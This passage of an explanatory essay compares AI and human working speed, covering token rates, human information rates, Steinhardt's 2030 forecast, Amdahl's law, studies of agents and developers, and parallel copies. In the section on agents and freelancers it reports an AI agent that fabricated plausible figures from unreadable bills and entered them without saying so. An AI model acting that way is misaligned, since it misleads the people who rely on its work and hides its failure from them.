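By the square-root rule, a dense model 100 times larger than another finishes first only if it solves the problem in less than a tenth as many tokens. On a well-equipped service, the larger model needs a much smaller reduction in tokens. If doubling the network lengthens each step from 8 to 11 milliseconds, as in the example based on Epoch AI's figures, the larger model finishes first when it uses a little over a quarter fewer tokens.

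A good test would run models of several sizes on the same chips and time how long each takes to reach a correct answer. No such measurement seems to exist for the leading models of 2026. Tests of models usually report accuracy, sometimes with the price or the number of tokens used, and the published speeds come from different chips serving different numbers of users.

A larger model can finish a task sooner even if it generates tokens more slowly, depending on how many tokens each attempt needs, how often attempts succeed and whether they run in parallel. Suppose a small model generates 300 tokens a second, needs 20,000 tokens for each attempt and succeeds 25% of the time, while a large one generates 60 tokens a second, needs 6,000 and succeeds 80% of the time. If each keeps trying until a perfect checker accepts its answer, the small model takes about four and a half minutes on average and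 the large one about two. But if the small model makes 16 attempts at the same time on separate chips, with the same checker, it has a 99% chance of a right answer after 67 seconds, while a single attempt by the large model takes 100 seconds.

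## On which tasks would a human-level AI be faster than people?

An AI's speed advantage on a task is the time a person needs divided by the time the AI needs to do the task equally well. A model that finds the right answer in 100 seconds is faster than a person who needs an hour, but slower than one who sees the answer at once. The ratio varies widely, partly because people do some tasks much faster than others, and partly because a lot of work consists of waiting for things that faster thinking can't speed up.

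### How fast people handle words

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), which combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants, found that adults silently read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, mainly because fiction uses shorter words. It put reading aloud at 183. Presenters usually speak at about 160 words a minute, but people still understood speech well at 275 in experiments mentioned in *A Lingering Question Addressed*. Typing is much slower, averaging 51 words a minute among 168,000 volunteers (The New York Times, 2024).

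A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, which is 88 times the average typing rate and 19 times the human reading rate. A supervisor would need 19 hours to read everything the model wrote in an hour.

The advantage is smaller if most of the output is reasoning that the user never sees. With ten tokens of reasoning for each token of the answer, the same model delivers about 410 words of finished text a minute, eight times the average typist's 51. But the typist's figure is for copying text, and people are slower when they have to work out what to write.

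### Ten bits a second

Words per minute can't compare typing with solving a puzzle. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, use bits instead, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A very good typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives

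2 words × 5 letters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

Typists depend on the predictability of ordinary text, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The calculation leaves out details such as how hard the typist presses each key because, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the measure counts only differences that change the result of the task.

Finger speed doesn't seem to limit how fast people process information. In blindfolded speedcubing, a player studies a Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes about 65 bits. One record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and needed only slightly longer to make the moves. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. The eye's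 light-sensitive cells can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, so nearly all of what they detect has no effect on what a person does.

Some measurements are well above 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister list 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech, but only 13 for listening to English. *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on how the brain assembles words, puts speech at 35 to 40 across languages. The figures for speaking and listening probably differ because they account for different amounts of context. A syllable is hard to predict from the previous one alone, but much easier to predict for a listener who has followed the whole conversation.

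Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that the estimate of 10 bits per second leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give a vastly higher rate, he said, though he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a brain-implant company, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, measured ten times a second. This figure is too high because it treats every position as equally likely at every moment, while real joints move smoothly and together. Still, the body's control systems clearly handle far more than 10 bits per second.

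By the calculation used for the typist, a model writing 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits per second, nearly 40 times the human figure. This doesn't mean it thinks 40 times as fast, because the measure describes how fast decisions come out and ignores the work behind each one. A chess player who spends five minutes choosing among 30 legal moves delivers about 5 bits, however much thought went into the choice. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before answering yes or no, its answer also delivers at most one bit.

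### Five times human speed by 2030

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) forecast that the language models of 2030 would think about five times as fast as people. He gave even odds that the figure would fall between 0.5 and 20 times human speed.

He took his figure for human thinking speed, 380 words (about 500 tokens) a minute, from a 2016 study of inner speech. It is close to the rates he had found for reading and listening. He measured the models' speed by timing them as they counted up from 1. In April 2023, GPT-4 produced 370 words a minute, almost exactly his human rate, and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 1,200.

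Steinhardt then considered how speed might change by 2030. Larger models would be slower, since making a network ten times larger cut its speed by a factor of about four in the open models he timed. Better chips and software would make models faster, and companies would have good commercial reasons to use them until customers stopped benefiting from extra speed. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt mainly concluded that he was very uncertain how these trends would balance.

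On raw speed, the forecast came true about four years early. Five times his estimate of the human rate is about 42 tokens a second, and Kimi K3 already generates 62. OpenAI claims more than 1,000 for Spark, which would be 120 times the human rate.

The human side of the comparison is much less certain. People seem to think in fragments, and the study of inner speech found that expanding those fragments into full sentences would give about 4,200 words a minute instead of 380. At the higher rate, a model needs 93 tokens a second to match a person, and Kimi K3 is slower than that. Neither rate is clearly the right one. Models tend to be wordy, so a word from a model may represent less thought than a word in someone's head. But the model's words may be working code or an argument with references, which a person would take far longer to produce.

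Steinhardt also cautioned against imagining such a model as a "sped-up human", because it would be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He preferred "sped-up worker".

### When only part of the job gets faster

Even a perfect measure of thinking speed would not give the time needed for a whole job. Suppose a person spends a share p of the job thinking, and an AI does that part s times as fast. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, so the whole job speeds up by a factor of

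1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued along these lines in 1967 about computers with many processors. Here is what it gives for three kinds of job:

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 5 times as fast | 50 times | 500 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.8 | 34 | 83 | 100 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

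Writing a mathematical proof requires almost nothing from the outside world, and proof-checking software can verify a formal proof without a human referee. Steinhardt expected mathematics to be one of the fields that AI accelerates most. He noted that the United States has only about 3,000 research mathematicians, so a large number of fast copies of an AI could produce ten times those mathematicians' annual output every few days.

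Software may be nearer the second row. Programs take time to build and test, and someone has to find out what the users want. If those steps take a tenth of the time and faster thinking doesn't shorten them, the whole job can never go more than ten times as fast, so raising the thinking speed from 50 to 500 times human speed hardly matters.

Laboratory biology could easily be in the third row, since faster thinking doesn't make cells grow faster. If a project takes a person 100 days and 80 of them are spent on experiments, even an AI that thought infinitely fast would need 80 days. The percentages for all these jobs are illustrations, because the time a scientist or programmer spends thinking is hard to separate from the rest of the day.

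How much faster an AI would negotiate depends on who is on the other side. An AI negotiating with a person has to wait while that person talks at 160 words a minute, consults a lawyer and takes a night to consider the offer. The AI can prepare much faster and never needs a break to work out a figure, but that might save only a small part of the calendar time. If two AIs negotiate with each other, the talking is faster too, and the remaining delay comes from the people who have to approve the deal.

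The formula assumes that the AI takes the same steps as the person. A scientist with better judgement might need only half as many experiments. In the laboratory example, that would cut the bench work from 80 days to 40 and make the project about 2.5 times as fast, a far bigger gain than faster thinking alone could bring. An AI might also run experiments in parallel that a person would run one after another, if the laboratory had enough equipment.

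### Agents and freelancers on the same jobs

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford timed people and AI agents on the same 16 office tasks, such as checking attendance data, building a model to predict stock prices and designing a company's web page. For each task they hired three qualified freelancers, who could use any software they liked, and recorded every click and keystroke. They tested four set-ups of AI agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Manus.

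On tasks that both the agents and the freelancers completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, so they were about 8.5 times as fast. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the researchers estimated running costs of $0.94 and $2.39 for two of the agents.

But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. One agent couldn't read the figures in photographs of bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Another had trouble with the company reports the user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. Even on the successful tasks, the 8.5 may overstate the agents' advantage, because two pieces of work can both pass the automatic checks without being equally good. Two of the three freelancers designed web pages that also worked on phones and tablets, and none of the agents did.

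The agents solved nearly everything by writing programs, even when designing a logo. This works very well for cleaning up a spreadsheet with 10,000 rows but badly for reading a crumpled receipt. Manus failed at one data task because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person fetched the files first, it completed the analysis correctly, and together they took 68.7% less time than a person working alone.

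Wang and colleagues also found that freelancers who handed individual steps to AI worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower because they had to check and repair the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because, by the paper's percentages, only about 12 of the 48 recorded human sessions involved AI, and people handed over the whole task in about three of those. People who delegate everything may also know the least about the work.

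The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they might be slower on the same tasks because many reason longer before they act.

### Twice the code, and not enough reviewers

A much larger set of data comes from a software company that shared its records on condition of anonymity. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 and counted their pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that colleagues normally review before the company adds them to its code.

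The company reached its target after ten months. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use the tools with how output changed over the same months for colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. Developers produced about 12% more when they first started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more. The gain was much larger in code written since 2022 (44%) than in older code (12%, which could be due to chance).

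A 1.5-fold overall gain is surprisingly small for tools that write code dozens of times faster than people type. If the tools sped up part of the developers' work 50-fold, that part would have taken only about a third of their time before. This estimate is rough, because developers may have used some of the time saved for work that doesn't appear in pull requests.

Reviewing the code became the slow step. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while reviewers increased only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. Changes labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than the same developer's other changes of similar size.

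The company coped mainly by letting people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He et al. point out that this measure would miss many defects, and code that becomes harder to maintain can take years to cause trouble.

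The researchers regard the company as close to a best case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had plenty of new code. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well. They used early-2025 tools, so the result may no longer hold, but it shows how fast text generation can fail to make a person's work faster.

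### Clicking and grasping

An AI is most likely to be slower than a person when a job consists of many small actions that each depend on the result of the last, such as using an unfamiliar program by mouse. For each action, the agent takes a picture of the screen, interprets it, decides where to click, and waits for the program to respond. Freelancers in the study by Wang and colleagues averaged 981 recorded actions per task. An agent that reasoned for 300 tokens before each action, at 60 tokens a second, would spend 82 minutes reasoning, while a person who took two seconds per action would finish the task in 33 minutes.

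The agents in the study mostly avoided this problem by writing programs, and needed only 34 actions on average. The counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent can enter a whole file in one action. An AI's speed advantage in office work may therefore depend heavily on whether the software lets a program do what a person does with a mouse.

An AI has less scope to outpace people at physical work. A robot that loses its grip on a glass has to react within a fraction of a second, and it can't carry the glass across the room 50 times faster without breaking something. People are also fast at this kind of work. The control of balance and movement that Sauerbrei mentioned runs constantly, without deliberate thought. Steinhardt expected robots to improve more slowly than software for similar reasons, and because data about the physical world is expensive to collect. He gave a 40% chance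 that a general-purpose model could assemble a scale-replica Ferrari without help by 2030.

### Many copies or one fast copy

A company that needs 1,000 contracts checked can run 1,000 copies of a model and finish in the time it takes to check one, though no single copy runs any faster. Extra copies may help little with one long proof in which every step depends on the last.

The developer will usually have enough hardware to run many copies, because it still has the chips that trained the model. Steinhardt calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3 could have run it for about 3,400 years at human thinking speed. For a model in 2030, he forecast 1.8 million years, with a 50% chance that the figure would fall between 400,000 and 10 million. The same calculation gives about 377,000 years for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These are years of thinking day and night, so each equals more than four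 ordinary working years.

A developer can exchange some of this quantity for speed. By Steinhardt's estimate, splitting a model across more chips can make it k² times as fast while reducing the total amount of text the chips produce by a factor of k. With k = 5, a model that thinks at five times human speed would reach 125 times, and the same chips would produce a fifth as much text. He illustrated the choice with two ways of using the hardware he expected in 2030:

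| | Speed of each copy | Work done | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 5 times human | 1.8 million person-years | 2.4 months |
| Faster copies | 125 times human | 360,000 person-years | 3 days |

By his rule, a model made 2.5 times as fast should cost about 1.6 times as much per token, but Anthropic charged six times as much for that speed-up when it introduced fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the difference may be profit, and some may come from delays when chips exchange results.

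Copies of a model could also learn faster than people by pooling their experience. Steinhardt suggested that a million copies could each learn from a day's work and then combine their parameter changes, giving every copy about 2,500 years of experience in a day. But this requires a model that can learn lasting skills from its work.

People who supervise fast copies face the same difficulty as the code reviewers. Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 would work for the equivalent of several human days before it needed outside correction. If that means three eight-hour days, a model working at 50 times human speed would need a person's attention about every half hour. With 1,000 such copies, one of them would need attention about every two seconds.

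### A dog with a thousand years to think

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed. He doubted that even a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. Running a mind faster doesn't help it solve a problem if it lacks the concepts the problem requires.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the distinction more precise in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence gets its ability from many smaller minds working together, such as the people in a company or many copies of an AI. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly in the way people are smarter than other animals. Speed can't explain why people do algebra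 and chimpanzees don't, because chimpanzees' neurons are about as fast as ours.

The main reply is that extra time lets a mind check its work and try more possibilities. A language model, unlike a dog, can do something like writing down an idea, rereading it a week later and noticing the mistake. With more time, a mind that can use notes and follow a proof can reach results that it would never reach at a first attempt. Human science works partly this way, since most important results took many people years of failed attempts.

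How much extra speed helps depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose an ordinary thinker has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem with each hour of work, and a much better thinker has a 5% chance. The better one needs about 20 hours on average. The ordinary one, running 50 times as fast, needs about 20,000 hours, or more than two years without a break. Even then, it needs a reliable way to recognise the answer, and its attempts must differ enough from each other. If it never generates the right kind of idea, its chance on each attempt is zero and more speed won't help. A thousand copies of the same model have this problem too, since they share parameters and tend to overlook the same things.

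Bostrom thought that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a fast mind could spend its extra time designing a better one. But Amdahl's law would limit the speedup, because the fast mind would still have to train and test each new design, and thinking faster would not make the chips finish a training run any sooner.
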